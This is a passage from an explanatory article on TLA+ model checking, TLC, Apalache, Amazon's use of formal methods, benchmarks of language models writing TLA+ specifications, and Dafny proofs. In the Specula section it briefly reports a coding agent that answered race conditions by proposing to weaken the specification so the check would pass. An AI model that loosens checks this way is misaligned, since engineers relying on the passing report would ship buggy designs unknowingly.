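Steps that change nothing are called stuttering steps. Allowing them lets engineers compare descriptions at different levels of detail. Suppose a second specification adds a variable for messages on the network. While a message travels, `at`, `done` and `debits` all stay the same. If the first specification required one of them to change at every step, the detailed design would violate it just by sending a message. With stuttering allowed, the detailed design implements the simple one exactly when its formula implies the simple formula. TLA+ users call this relation refinement. Stuttering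 also lets TLA+ describe systems that finish, since their behaviours continue forever without any change.

### Two debits in four steps

With two workers, A and B, TLC reports that `AtMostOnce` fails and prints this trace:

| Step | A is at | B is at | done | debits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | read | read | FALSE | 0 |
| A reads | debit | read | FALSE | 0 |
| B reads | debit | debit | FALSE | 0 |
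| A debits | end | debit | TRUE | 1 |
| B debits | end | end | TRUE | 2 |

B acts on information that A has already made out of date. The model has only six complete runs, and four of them charge the customer twice. This doesn't show how often the bug would occur in practice, because the specification contains no probabilities. On a real server, the gap between reading and debiting might last a millisecond, so nearly every run would be one of the two harmless ones, and tests could pass for months. Once engineers have the trace, they can force the same order of steps in a test. Eisele's test for the inventory bug does this by holding each caller just after the check until both have passed it.

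To repair the design, the engineer replaces the two actions with one:

```
Handle(w) == /\ at[w] = "read"
             /\ at' = [at EXCEPT ![w] = "end"]
             /\ done' = TRUE
             /\ debits' = IF done THEN debits ELSE debits + 1

Next == \E w \in Workers : Handle(w)
```

In the last line of `Handle`, `done` has no prime, so it refers to the value before the step. Reading and debiting now happen in one step, so no other worker can act between them. The model has four reachable states: nobody has handled the request, A has, B has, or both have. The count of debits is 0 in the first and 1 in the others, so the rule holds. In the real program, a database transaction could make the two operations atomic. TLC checks only the model, so it cannot show whether the program does this.

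### How TLC searches

During its search, TLC keeps a queue of states whose successors it hasn't yet examined and a set of all the states it has found (Yu, Manolios and Lamport, *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications*, 1999).

1. TLC computes every state that satisfies `Init`, checks the invariants on each, and puts them in the queue and the set.
2. It takes the state at the front of the queue and computes every state that one step of `Next` can lead to.
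3. If a successor is already in the set, TLC ignores it. Otherwise it checks the invariants, adds the state to the set with a pointer to its predecessor, and puts it at the back of the queue.
4. If an invariant fails, TLC follows the pointers back to an initial state and prints the trace. If the queue runs out first, the model passes.

This is breadth-first search. On the faulty design, TLC finds one state at the start, two states one step away, three at two steps, three at three steps, and the state with two debits at four steps. Because TLC reaches nearer states first, the counterexample is as short as possible and needs no shrinking. Yu and colleagues guarantee the shortest counterexample only when TLC runs on a single thread.

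TLC also reports a deadlock when it finds a state with no successor. In the account model, no further step is possible once both workers finish, so the engineer has to turn this check off.

To save space, the set holds a 64-bit fingerprint of each state instead of the state itself. A fingerprint is a hash, a number computed from the values of all the variables. Two different states could have the same fingerprint, and TLC would then wrongly ignore the second one. If fingerprints behave like random numbers, the chance of any collision among n states is about n²/2⁶⁵, or roughly one in 37 million for a million states and 3% for a billion. A collision hides a bug only if every route to the bug passes through the ignored state.

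### What must eventually happen

A design that never debits anything also satisfies `AtMostOnce`. To rule it out, the engineer can add a liveness property, `<>(debits = 1)`. The symbol `<>` means "eventually", so the property requires every behaviour to reach a state with one debit.

The repaired design fails this check at first. The specification allows stuttering steps, so it allows a behaviour in which the workers do nothing forever. The engineer needs to add a fairness condition to rule this out. Weak fairness, written `WF_vars(Next)`, requires that if a step of `Next` stays possible, one eventually happens. With that condition, the repaired design passes.

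Strong fairness also covers an action that repeatedly becomes possible and then impossible. Suppose a worker is waiting for a lock that other workers keep taking and releasing. The lock never stays free, so weak fairness allows the worker to wait forever. Strong fairness requires that the worker eventually gets the lock. An engineer who assumes strong fairness has to make sure that the real lock guarantees this.

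A liveness violation is an infinite behaviour, and in a finite model it must eventually repeat a state. TLC therefore looks for a reachable loop that satisfies the fairness conditions but in which the required event never happens. The 1999 version couldn't do this, but current versions can. According to TLA+'s *Codebase Architecture Walkthrough*, the trace TLC prints for a liveness violation isn't guaranteed to be the shortest.

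Liveness matters most when machines fail. Suppose the developers can't make the whole operation atomic. Instead, a worker claims the request by setting `done` in one atomic step, and debits the account in the next. A second worker that finds `done` set will stop, so no request causes two debits. Now let a worker crash between the two steps:

```
Crash(w) == /\ at[w] = "debit"
            /\ at' = [at EXCEPT ![w] = "end"]
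            /\ UNCHANGED <<done, debits>>
```

`AtMostOnce` still holds in every reachable state, but the liveness property fails in three steps. A claims the request, A crashes, and B finds the request claimed and stops. The record then contains a withdrawal that never happened. The single atomic step avoids this fault because a crash can only come before or after it. But both workers could still crash before handling the request, and then neither would charge it, so the liveness property also needs the assumption that at least one worker survives.

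Some requirements can't be expressed in TLA+. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, explains that every property must hold for each behaviour separately. An engineer therefore can't directly state that something is possible, for example that a customer could still empty the account from any state. Statistical requirements, such as a limit on the response time of 95% of requests, can't be expressed either, because they compare many behaviours. If a property spans several steps, the engineer has to rewrite it with an extra variable that stores the history.

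### Why the constants stay small

A system of n processes with k local states each can have up to kⁿ combinations of those states. Each worker has three local states in the faulty design and two in the repaired one. The next table shows how the models grow, assuming TLC continues past the first violation.

| Workers | Combinations of three local states | Reachable states, faulty design | Reachable states, repaired design |
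|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| 5 | 243 | 437 | 32 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 197,854 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 3,486,784,401 | 23,246,277,916 | 1,048,576 |

The faulty design has more reachable states than combinations because the same local states can occur with different values of `debits`. At 100,000 states a second, checking the model with 20 workers would take almost three days, and its fingerprints alone would fill about 186 gigabytes. *The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a group of computers electing a leader. The model grows from 38 states with three computers to more than a million with nine.

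The table also shows that coarser steps make a model much smaller, but TLC no longer checks what happens in the middle of a step. An engineer who started with `Handle` would have missed the race between the two workers.

Some models have infinitely many states, for example because a queue can grow forever. The engineer then adds a constraint, such as a maximum queue length of three, and TLC doesn't explore beyond states that violate it.

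TLC can miss faults when the model's constants are small. Suppose that, to save space, the account's record keeps only the two most recently charged identifiers. In a model with two requests, no identifier is ever dropped from the record, and `AtMostOnce` holds for each request. With a third request, four steps break it: charge the first, charge the second, charge the third (which pushes the first out of the record), and charge a retry of the first. Engineers can gain more confidence by raising each constant until the run takes too long, but TLC can't establish that the next value is safe too.

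### Solvers and proofs

Apalache, another model checker for TLA+, is symbolic, which means that it doesn't visit states one at a time. It turns the question into a logical formula and passes it to an SMT solver, an automatic logic engine. To look for a violation after exactly four steps, it makes five copies of the variables, numbered 0 to 4, and asks for values that satisfy

Init(s₀) ∧ Next(s₀, s₁) ∧ Next(s₁, s₂) ∧ Next(s₂, s₃) ∧ Next(s₃, s₄) ∧ debits₄ > 1

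If the solver finds such values, they are a counterexample. If it shows that none exist, no run of exactly four steps ends in a violation, and Apalache tries five steps, then six, up to a limit. The constants still have fixed values, but Apalache can handle some models with far too many states for TLC to list. Its running time is harder to predict than TLC's. Andrew Helwer, a TLA+ developer, warns in *The changing role of finite-state model checking* (2026) that a simple change to a formula can turn a check that takes less than a second into one that never finishes in time. He thinks engineers still use TLC largely because they can understand what it does.

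To cover any number of workers, someone has to write a proof. The TLA+ Proof System, TLAPS, checks such proofs. The usual method needs an inductive invariant, a statement that is true initially and that every possible step preserves. `AtMostOnce` is true of the repaired design but isn't inductive. A state in which `done` is false and `debits` is 1 satisfies it, and `Handle` leads from there to 2. The system can never reach that state, but the proof has to exclude it. A stronger statement does so:

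```
Inv == debits = IF done THEN 1 ELSE 0
```

Initially `done` is false and `debits` is 0, so `Inv` holds. If `done` is false when a worker handles the request, `debits` goes from 0 to 1 and `done` becomes true. If `done` is already true, neither changes. So `Inv` always holds, and it implies `AtMostOnce`. The argument doesn't depend on the number of workers.

Finding an inductive invariant is much harder for a real system. Before TLC existed, Yu, Lamport and two others tried to prove the correctness of a protocol that keeps processors' memory caches consistent. Two person-years produced a 1,900-line specification and about 6,000 lines of proof. They built TLC partly to test proposed invariants before trying to prove them. Mészáros and colleagues say the automation in TLAPS is still limited, particularly for liveness. Helwer expects the economics to change because, since the summer of 2026,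 companies have sold automatically generated proofs that have a decent chance of succeeding, although people can't follow them.

### The record at Amazon

*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) is the best-known account of TLA+ in industry. At the time, seven teams at Amazon's cloud business had used TLA+ on ten large systems. New users needed two to three weeks to learn the language and get useful results.

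One of these systems was DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. Tim Rath, who designed its replication and fault-tolerance mechanisms, had already tested the code on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages. He had also found several bugs by writing informal proofs. He then spent a couple of weeks learning TLA+ and writing a specification, and ran TLC on a cluster of ten machines. TLC found a bug that could lose data if a particular sequence of failures and recoveries overlapped with other work, and the shortest trace leading to it had 35 steps.

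Nobody is likely to think of such a sequence. If only two events could happen at each step, there would be 2³⁵, or about 34 billion, sequences of 35 steps. TLC can often check a design with this many sequences because many of them lead to the same state, and it examines each state only once.

Another engineer, Bogdan Munteanu, wrote a specification of an algorithm with a known bug that had surfaced only after months of testing. TLC found the bug in seconds. When Munteanu added a fix that the team had already designed and reviewed, TLC found another way for the same problem to occur, but a second fix passed the check.

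These reports come from engineers who had chosen TLA+ and were promoting it inside the company, and nobody ran a controlled comparison with other methods. Their belief that they wouldn't have found these bugs any other way is a judgement, though a fairly credible one for DynamoDB, where the bug had survived design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing. In another case, two engineers independently wrote quite different specifications of the same algorithm and found the same bug, so the result didn't depend on one person's style. The company also kept using TLA+, and Amazon Web Services (2023) reported more than 100 TLA+ models in its code repositories.

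TLA+ suits systems like these partly because their worst bugs are often in the design, so even code that follows the design faithfully will fail. The engineer can also write a lost message, a crash or a restart as another action, as with `Crash` above, and TLC will try it at every point where it could occur. People tend to dismiss rare combinations, but Amazon's storage service S3 was then handling 1.1 million requests a second, so something that happens once in a billion requests would happen about every 15 minutes.

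Newcombe and colleagues also describe a kind of failure their models couldn't predict. A server slows down for a moment, its clients time out and retry, and the retries slow it down further. Every step follows the rules and the system eventually makes progress, but customers can't use it.

### Quint

The notation puts many programmers off. Amazon's engineers could write in PlusCal, a language closer to ordinary pseudocode that a tool translates into TLA+, and some of them were more productive that way. Quint is a separate language with the same underlying logic and a syntax closer to everyday programming. In Quint, the repaired action looks like this:

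```
action handle(w) = all {
  at.get(w) == "read",
  at' = at.set(w, "end"),
  done' = true,
  debits' = if (done) debits else debits + 1,
}
```

Quint checks names and types before anything runs. It also has a simulator that tries out runs of the model, and it can pass the specification to Apalache for a more thorough check.

The November 2026 edition of *Technology Radar*, a twice-yearly review of software tools by the consultancy Thoughtworks, places TLA+ and Quint in Assess, the third of its four categories, after Adopt and Trial. Thoughtworks says it included TLA+ because coding agents have made it easier to use and more valuable. It recommends Quint to teams that want a friendlier syntax, because Quint specifications are easier for people to review, particularly when an agent has written them.

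## TLA+ specifications written by language models

A coding agent can write the TLA+ specification as well as the program. TLC checks only the specification, so a specification that misdescribes the code can pass every check. Suppose an agent reads the bank's server code and produces the specification with the single action `Handle`, and TLC finds no violation. If the server actually reads the record in one database call and debits the account in another, customers can still pay twice, and TLC's clean report makes people less likely to look for the bug.

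Language models asked to specify a particular system are prone to reproducing a published specification instead, because they have seen so many. *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+?* (2026), an article for SIGOPS, the operating-systems group of the Association for Computing Machinery, describes asking Claude to specify etcd, a distributed database whose servers stay in agreement through an algorithm called Raft. Claude's specification parsed, ran in TLC and looked polished, but it was the one from the appendix of the Raft paper, with very little about etcd in it.

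That specification would help someone who wants to know whether Raft is sound. An engineer looking for bugs in etcd needs one that splits each operation into the same steps as etcd's code and stores data the same way.

### Comparing a specification with a log

Engineers can check whether a specification fits a running system by a method called trace validation:

1. The engineer adds logging statements to the code at the points that correspond to steps of the specification. Each log line records which action ran and the new values of some variables.
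2. The system runs and writes a log.
3. The engineer, or a tool, matches the names in the log to the names in the specification.
4. TLC searches for a behaviour of the specification that agrees with every line of the log, in order. If it gets stuck, the next line shows where the code and the specification disagree.

For the account, suppose the server writes a line whenever a worker finishes with the request. The engineer loads these lines into a list, `Log`, and adds a variable `i` for the number of the next line to match:

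```
TraceInit == Init /\ i = 1

TraceNext == /\ i <= Len(Log)
             /\ Handle(Log[i].worker)
             /\ done' = Log[i].done
             /\ debits' = Log[i].debits
             /\ i' = i + 1
```

Each step must now satisfy `Handle` and produce the values in the log. The engineer then gives TLC the invariant `i <= Len(Log)`, which fails only if TLC matches the whole log, so a violation means the log is consistent with the specification.

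On an ordinary run, A charges the customer, and B finds the request in the record and stops. Both lines of the log show one debit, which `Handle` allows. If the two workers overlap, the second line shows two debits. But `done` is already true after A's step, so `Handle` must leave `debits` at 1, and TLC can't match line 2 to the specification. The log omits the variable `at`, but TLC works out the missing values.

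When the code and the specification don't match, either one could be wrong. If the bank asked for a single atomic operation, the code has a bug. If the specification was supposed to describe the code as it stands, the agent has to replace `Handle` with `Read` and `Debit`, and TLC will then find the double charge.

*Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard and colleagues, 2024) describes how engineers used this method on the production code of a Microsoft platform for cloud services that several organisations share. They thought full verification would take too much time and expertise at the outset, so they kept their ordinary tests, wrote TLA+ specifications, and used trace validation to check the existing implementation against the specifications. A recurring two-day workshop taught the team TLA+. The engineers credit the work with preventing six bugs.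 They wrote the specifications themselves, so their success supports the method but doesn't show how well language models can use it.

### SysMoBench

Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, built a benchmark around trace validation. A language model receives the source code of a real system and a list of the actions to describe, and has to write a specification that TLC can run. There are eleven systems:

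- Four are parts of Asterinas, an operating system written in Rust. Three are locks and one is a buffer, and they have between 186 and 615 lines of code.
- Four are larger distributed systems of 2,159 to 5,360 lines. They are the Raft code in etcd and in Redis, the replication protocol in Xline, and the way servers elect a leader in the coordination service ZooKeeper.
- Three are distributed programs that a compiler called PGo generated, the longest with 3,163 lines.

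Each specification goes through four stages.

| Stage | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | SANY, the TLA+ parser, reads the file | 100% if the whole file parses, at most 50% if only separate actions do |
| Execution | TLC runs the specification without checking any rules | Share of its actions that TLC reaches without an error |
| Conformance | Trace validation against logs of the real system | Share of the code's logged actions that match |
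| Invariants | TLC checks safety and liveness rules that the researchers wrote | Share of the rules that hold |

Specifications use different variable names, so another language model translates the log entries and rules into each specification's names. The researchers inspected these translations and found them correct.

In the original experiments, four language models from 2025 had five attempts at each system, with up to three rounds of repair per attempt, and only the best result counted. On a spinlock, the simplest of the systems, all four got full marks for syntax and execution and at least 80% for conformance. On etcd, only Claude Sonnet 4 reached the conformance stage. Its specification scored 7.7% for conformance and satisfied 69% of the invariants. Another agent, which used the same model to translate the code statement by statement, scored 15% for conformance and 92% for invariants.

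So a specification can obey nearly all the rules while matching hardly any of the code. One likely reason is that TLC reached only a quarter of the actions in Sonnet 4's first etcd specification. An action that never happens can't break a safety rule, though it can easily break a liveness rule. Across the benchmark, the specifications violated 8.3% of the safety properties and 41.9% of the liveness properties. Many lacked the right fairness conditions, and others had structural errors that stopped progress earlier.

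By May 2026, the team had tested eleven newer language models and changed how it measures conformance. The new method, transition validation, cuts each log into windows, each containing the state before a step, the action, and the state after it. TLC checks each window separately. In the account log with two debits, the window for A passes and the window for B fails, so `Handle` gets a pass rate of 50%. This method tests every recorded step and shows which actions fail, whereas a check of the whole log has to stop at the first mismatch.

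SIGOPS reports that most of the newer models scored close to 100% on syntax and between 30% and 92% on execution. Average scores were about 46% on conformance and about 41% on invariants. Invariant scores ranged from 16% to 81%, with Gemini 3.1 scoring highest. Nearly every model did well on the locks, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 25% overall on Redis's Raft code and on Xline. The conformance scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2025 because the method changed as well as the models.

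Claude Sonnet's specification of ZooKeeper contains a typical error. ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader over several rounds, and each server keeps one vote per sender, so a new vote replaces that sender's old one. Sonnet's specification instead added every vote to a set and never removed any, which is a common pattern in textbooks. After a server changed its vote, a later check for a majority could still count the old vote, which the real system had already discarded.

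The same specification also mishandled messages from a later round. When a ZooKeeper server in round 1 receives a message from round 2, it sets its round to 2 and then processes the message. Sonnet merged these two steps into one action and allowed it only if the message's round was no later than the server's. A server in the specification therefore couldn't process the message, although real servers process such messages in every election.

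If a specification allows impossible states, TLC may report violations that can't happen in the real system, and engineers waste time on them. TLC may also miss real bugs when the specification leaves out states that the system reaches, because it never checks those states.

### How much help the prompts give

The benchmark's prompts already contain much of what an engineer would have to work out. The etcd prompt lists the message types, the four server states and the voting rules, and it tells the language model to leave out snapshots and configuration changes. In a review of *SysMoBench* (2026), Murat Demirbas argues that deciding what to leave out is the hardest skill in TLA+ and that the benchmark makes this decision for the language model. On this view, the 2025 results, already poor, overstate how well language models can write specifications.

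Cheng and colleagues chose the level of detail to match earlier work that used specifications to find bugs. Their later experience also answers part of the criticism. According to SIGOPS, coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can now read a repository and choose what to describe.

Demirbas also worries that the conformance score may penalise good abstraction. Suppose the bank's server does put the whole operation in one database transaction, but logs the read and the debit on separate lines. `Handle` then describes the operation correctly, but it takes one step where the log has two. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a specification with coarser steps than the log can fail the check. Demirbas would also like more variety in the systems, since five of the seven distributed ones are variations on consensus or leader election.

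### Specifications from plain English

Engineers often want to check a design before any code exists, when they have only an English description. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) tested 30 language models on writing specifications from such descriptions. For the descriptions, they used the comments in 205 specifications from the TLA+ Foundation's public examples. The test set had 26 specifications. They ran 25 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on all 26 with four styles of prompt, two of which also included part of the original specification.

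With the best prompting style for each check, 26.6% of the specifications parsed and 8.6% passed TLC. The paper presents these as the best results, but they are averages over all 25 open-weight models, some of them very small. GPT-5, which the researchers tested separately, produced 26 specifications that parsed, of which 7 (27%) passed TLC. A version of DeepSeek R1 with 8 billion parameters produced 14 that passed TLC when the prompt explained each part of a specification in turn, while the version with 70 billion produced none.

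Many of the errors came from following the conventions of other languages. The models ended lines with semicolons, used mathematical symbols where the parser requires `/\` or `\in`, and left out the line of equals signs that closes a TLA+ file. Models specialised for programming did worse than general ones.

The comparison between prompt styles is less reliable. For the open-weight models, three of the four styles produced no TLC passes, but the researchers attribute more than 97% of those failures to the test setup, such as modules that TLC couldn't find. GPT-5's seven passes came from one of these three styles.

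In *TLA+-Bench*, the same group (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) then showed how strongly such figures depend on the definition of success. They gave three leading models from 2025 one attempt at writing each of 100 specifications from a description. TLC checked the 300 results using the original specifications' configuration files, which refer to constants and rules by name.

| What counts as success | Share of 300 |
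|---|---|
| TLC passes, and the prompt supplied the names | 18.7% |
| TLC passes, and the model had to recover the names | 10.0% |
| As above, and the specification leaves its initial state and obeys a rule about behaviour | 4.0% |

The most common failure was mismatched names. One model wrote a valid TLA+ specification of a clock but named its main formula `Spec`, while the configuration file used `HC`, so TLC couldn't run it. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best of the three models, with 87% of its specifications parsing and 16% passing. Its pass rate was 26% when it was given the names.

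The researchers also report a stricter figure of 1.7%, which is hard to interpret. They replaced each invariant with `TRUE` and counted the passes that then failed. Since no state can violate `TRUE`, the replacement should turn a pass into a failure only if another part of the specification also uses the invariant.

Several differences explain why the SysMoBench scores are much higher than 8.6%. The 2026 SysMoBench run used leading models, while the study with 30 models relied mainly on small open-weight ones. SysMoBench also allowed repairs and, in the 2025 experiments, counted the best of five attempts. Even without repairs, if each attempt had a 26.6% chance of parsing, at least one of five independent attempts would parse about 79% of the time. The models in the other two studies had one attempt and no feedback from the tools.

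The scores also measure different things. A conformance score of 46% is an average of partial marks for individual actions, so it doesn't mean that 46% of the specifications match their systems. Bisharat and colleagues give no partial credit, but they never compare a specification with a running system.

### Specula

The SysMoBench team also develops Specula, a tool that derives specifications from code and uses them to look for bugs. An early version won the TLA+ community's first challenge on generative AI. *Presentation of the TLAi+ Challenge Winning Project* describes how that version combined a language model with an analyser that follows the code's control flow, then applied trace validation. Bisharat and colleagues note that the Raft specification took about an hour and a half of manual effort.

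The current version gives a coding agent a sequence of tasks:

1. The agent reads the code, its history and its bug reports, compares the code with any paper it is based on, and writes a brief on what the specification should cover.
2. It writes the specification, a bounded version for TLC, a version for trace validation, and instructions for adding the log statements.
3. It alternates between trace validation and model checking. When TLC finds a counterexample, the agent decides whether the cause is a bug in the code, an error in the specification or an issue that the developers already know about.
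4. For each suspected bug, it studies the source and the developers' discussions and writes a test that triggers the bug in the real system.

The final test prevents errors in the specification from producing false bug reports. If the real program charges the account twice, the bug is real no matter how badly the specification describes everything else. Specula can therefore find bugs with an imperfect specification, but such a specification can't assure an engineer that no bugs remain.

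Agents make mistakes in the third step. In his newsletter Computer Things, Wayne describes an agent that fixed its own syntax errors after reading the parser's messages, but often responded to a race condition by suggesting that the specification be changed to say races were acceptable. In the account example, this would be like replacing `debits <= 1` with `debits <= 2`, after which TLC would pass the faulty design with two workers.

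Specula gets full marks for conformance and invariants on the current SysMoBench tasks, according to SIGOPS. The team reporting this built both the tool and the benchmark, and Specula corrects its specifications using the same kind of check that the benchmark scores. The workflow still seems to help considerably, since language models alone average 46%, although a stronger model may account for some of the difference.

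The team has since moved on to larger programs. The 48 systems in *Specula* (2026) range from 2,000 to 95,000 lines in seven programming languages and include the database MongoDB and GCC's library for parallel programs. The agent was Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting. According to Specula's documentation, lower settings find noticeably fewer bugs. *Lamport Agent* (2025) is a similar tool. Its developer also claims that language models can write precise specifications from large production codebases and find subtle race conditions in them, and gives DeepSeek's file system 3FS as an example.

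### What a matching log leaves open

Let C be the set of behaviours that the code can produce, L the behaviours in the recorded logs, and S the behaviours that the specification allows. An engineer wants to know that

C ⊆ S

because any safety rule that holds for all of S then holds for the code too. Trace validation shows only that L ⊆ S.

A specification that allowed every possible step would match every log, but TLC would catch it because it would break the invariants. A specification that allows too little tends to satisfy the invariants, and trace validation exposes it only if some log contains the missing behaviour. `Handle` allows too little. The two workers rarely overlap, so nearly every log from the faulty server will show one debit, and `Handle` will match those logs.

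More logs help only if they cover different parts of the code. In one SysMoBench run, the logs contained no windows for one way of acquiring a lock in Asterinas because the system had never used it, so they could not reveal errors in the specification of that action.

Logs can also leave out details that trace validation needs. To save space, SysMoBench records a Raft server's list of entries as its length and the term of its last entry (a number that increases with each election). A list with the terms 1, 1, 3 then looks the same as one with 1, 2, 3. Trace validation therefore can't properly check Raft actions that depend on the term of an entry in the middle, and the team currently loosens the check by hand in such cases.

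Logs can't be used to check fairness conditions, because no finite log can violate one. An engineer who adds `WF_vars(Next)` to the account specification therefore has to argue from the server's design that some worker will eventually act.

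## How Dafny proves a program

A Dafny proof is about the program text itself, so unlike trace validation, it doesn't depend on which runs were logged. Rustan Leino designed the language at Microsoft Research and presented it in *Dafny* (2010) as a way to prove full correctness with an automatic solver. Until then, people had mostly written such proofs on paper or in interactive tools.

Dafny programs are sequential, so a proof can't rule out the race between two workers in the TLA+ model. The example here is a single program that processes a list of withdrawals, each a new request.

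### The account program in Dafny

The specification needs a precise definition of the right final balance. A function called `Run` provides it by recursion on the last withdrawal:

```dafny
ghost function Run(balance: int, amounts: seq<int>): int
  decreases |amounts|
{
  if |amounts| == 0 then balance
  else
    var before := Run(balance, amounts[..|amounts| - 1]);
    var last := amounts[|amounts| - 1];
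    if last <= before then before - last else before
}
```

The type `seq<int>` is a list of integers, `|amounts|` is its length, and `amounts[..i]` is its first i elements. Positions are numbered from 0. If there are no withdrawals, the function returns the opening balance. Otherwise it computes the balance before the last withdrawal and subtracts that withdrawal if the balance covers it.

The program itself uses a loop:

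```dafny
method ApplyWithdrawals(balance: int, amounts: seq<int>)
  returns (r: int)
  requires balance >= 0
  requires forall k :: 0 <= k < |amounts| ==> amounts[k] > 0
  ensures r == Run(balance, amounts)
{
  r := balance;
  var i := 0;
  while i < |amounts|
    invariant 0 <= i <= |amounts|
    invariant r == Run(balance, amounts[..i])
    decreases |amounts| - i
  {
    assert amounts[..i + 1][..i] == amounts[..i];
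    if amounts[i] <= r {
      r := r - amounts[i];
    }
    i := i + 1;
  }
  assert amounts[..i] == amounts;
}
```

The `requires` lines are the preconditions and the `ensures` line is the postcondition, and together they form the method's contract. The second invariant connects the loop to the specification. After the first i withdrawals, `r` is the balance that `Run` gives for those withdrawals.

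The word `ghost` marks code that exists only for the proof. The compiler leaves out ghost functions, invariants and assertions. Dafny checks that no ghost value flows into an ordinary variable, so leaving out ghost code can't change what the program computes.

A `decreases` line gives a termination measure, a value that must get smaller with every loop pass or recursive call and can't fall forever. In the loop, the measure is the number of withdrawals still to process. Hoare's rules don't prove that a program stops, so Dafny uses this measure to prove it separately.

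Termination matters for specification functions too. Suppose someone defined `Bad(x)` as `Bad(x) + 1`. The solver would treat the definition as a fact, subtract `Bad(x)` from both sides and get 0 = 1. It could then prove anything from that contradiction, including that a faulty program is correct. Dafny rejects the definition because the recursive call doesn't reduce any measure.

Some facts about `Run` need a proof of their own. A lemma is a ghost method whose postcondition is the fact to prove:

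```dafny
lemma NeverOverdrawn(balance: int, amounts: seq<int>)
  requires balance >= 0
  ensures Run(balance, amounts) >= 0
  decreases |amounts|
{
  if |amounts| > 0 {
    NeverOverdrawn(balance, amounts[..|amounts| - 1]);
  }
}
```

This is a proof by induction. The recursive call establishes that the balance before the last withdrawal is not negative. `Run` then subtracts the last withdrawal only if the balance covers it, so the result isn't negative either. Dafny tries simple inductions by itself and may accept this lemma with an empty body.

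The method has eight lines of specification and proof for six lines of code, not counting `Run` or the lemma. That is typical. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) notes that even a simple method can need more lines of annotation than executable code.

### From the program to a formula

When a developer runs Dafny on this file, it goes through a chain of tools:

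1. Dafny translates the program into Boogie, a small intermediate language for verification. The translation turns everything that needs proof into an `assert` statement and everything the proof may rely on into an `assume` statement.
2. Boogie computes a logical formula, the verification condition, which is true only if no assertion can fail.
3. The SMT solver Z3 looks for values that make the formula false. If it shows that none exist, the method is correct with respect to its contract.
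4. Dafny compiles the program to an ordinary language such as C#, Java, JavaScript or Go. The 2010 version stopped after the proof, because it had no compiler yet.

The second step uses weakest preconditions. For a statement S and a condition Q, the weakest precondition wp(S, Q) is the least demanding condition that must hold before S so that S can't go wrong and, if it finishes, Q holds afterwards. Leino's lecture notes, *Specification and Verification of Object-Oriented Software*, give these rules:

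| Statement S | wp(S, Q) |
|---|---|
| x := E | Q with E in place of x |
| assert E | E ∧ Q |
| assume E | E ⇒ Q |
| S₁; S₂ | wp(S₁, wp(S₂, Q)) |
| if E then S₁ else S₂ | (E ⇒ wp(S₁, Q)) ∧ (¬E ⇒ wp(S₂, Q)) |

The symbol ∧ means "and", ⇒ means "implies", and ¬ means "not". The assignment rule works backwards, from what must be true after an assignment to what must be true before it. Suppose `r` must be at least 0 after `r := r - a`. Replacing `r` with `r - a` in that condition gives r − a ≥ 0, or a ≤ r. So the subtraction is safe exactly when the withdrawal is no larger than the current balance.

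A loop is harder because nobody knows in advance how many passes it will make. The rule therefore relies on the invariant. For a loop with condition E, invariant J and body S, the weakest precondition of Q is

J ∧ (∀xs: J ∧ E ⇒ wp(S, J)) ∧ (∀xs: J ∧ ¬E ⇒ Q)

Here xs are the variables that the body changes, `r` and `i`, and ∀xs means "for all values of xs". The invariant must hold when the loop starts. Whenever the invariant and the loop condition hold, one pass of the body must preserve the invariant. When the loop ends, the invariant and the negation of the loop condition must together imply Q.

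Boogie has no special machinery for this. The translation simply replaces the loop with code that doesn't repeat. In simplified form, with J for the two invariants together, the account loop becomes:

```
assert J;
havoc r, i;
assume J;
if (i < |amounts|) {
  if (amounts[i] <= r) { r := r - amounts[i]; }
  i := i + 1;
  assert J;
  assume false;
}
assert r == Run(balance, amounts);
```

The `havoc` statement gives `r` and `i` arbitrary values, and `assume J` keeps only values that satisfy the invariant. These include every state possible before a pass of the loop, so checking one pass covers all of them. The line `assume false` ends the path through the body after its assertion has been checked, so only a path on which the loop has finished reaches the last line.

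The whole verification condition for a method is then

Axioms ⇒ wp(assume Pre; body; assert Post, true)

Pre and Post are the method's precondition and postcondition. The axioms describe integers, lists and functions such as `Run`. The final `true` adds no requirement, because the assertions already contain everything to prove.

### One obligation by hand

The most interesting part of the account proof is that one pass preserves the second invariant. Write b for the opening balance and A for the list. The calculation starts at the end of the body and moves up:

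| Position in the loop body | What must hold there |
|---|---|
| At the end | r = Run(b, A[..i]) |
| Before `i := i + 1` | r = Run(b, A[..i+1]) |
| Before `r := r - amounts[i]` | r − A[i] = Run(b, A[..i+1]) |

The `if` statement combines the last two lines. Before it, the solver has to show

(A[i] ≤ r ⇒ r − A[i] = Run(b, A[..i+1])) ∧ (A[i] > r ⇒ r = Run(b, A[..i+1]))

It may assume that i is a valid position in the list and that r = Run(b, A[..i]).

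The list A[..i+1] isn't empty, so `Run` uses its last element, A[i], and the balance before it, Run(b, A[..i]). By the invariant, that balance is r. If A[i] ≤ r, `Run` returns r − A[i], as the first half requires. Otherwise it returns r, as the second half requires. This argument works for a list of any length.

It also uses several facts about lists that a person would hardly notice:

- A[..i+1] has i + 1 elements, and the last one is A[i].
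- Removing the last element of A[..i+1] leaves A[..i].
- At the start, A[..0] is empty, so `Run` returns the opening balance.
- At the end, i is the length of the list, so A[..i] is all of A.

Z3 gets the lengths and individual elements from Dafny's axioms, but equalities between whole lists are harder. Two lists are equal if they have the same length and the same elements, but Z3 applies that rule only when the equality appears somewhere in the problem. Leino explains this for sets and says that Dafny encodes lists in a similar way. The two `assert` lines in the program therefore state the equalities, which Z3 has to prove and can then use in the rest of the proof.

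Now take the faulty program from the section on property-based testing, which compares each withdrawal with the opening balance. Its `if` statement tests `amounts[i] <= balance`, so the first half of the obligation becomes

A[i] ≤ b ⇒ r − A[i] = Run(b, A[..i+1])

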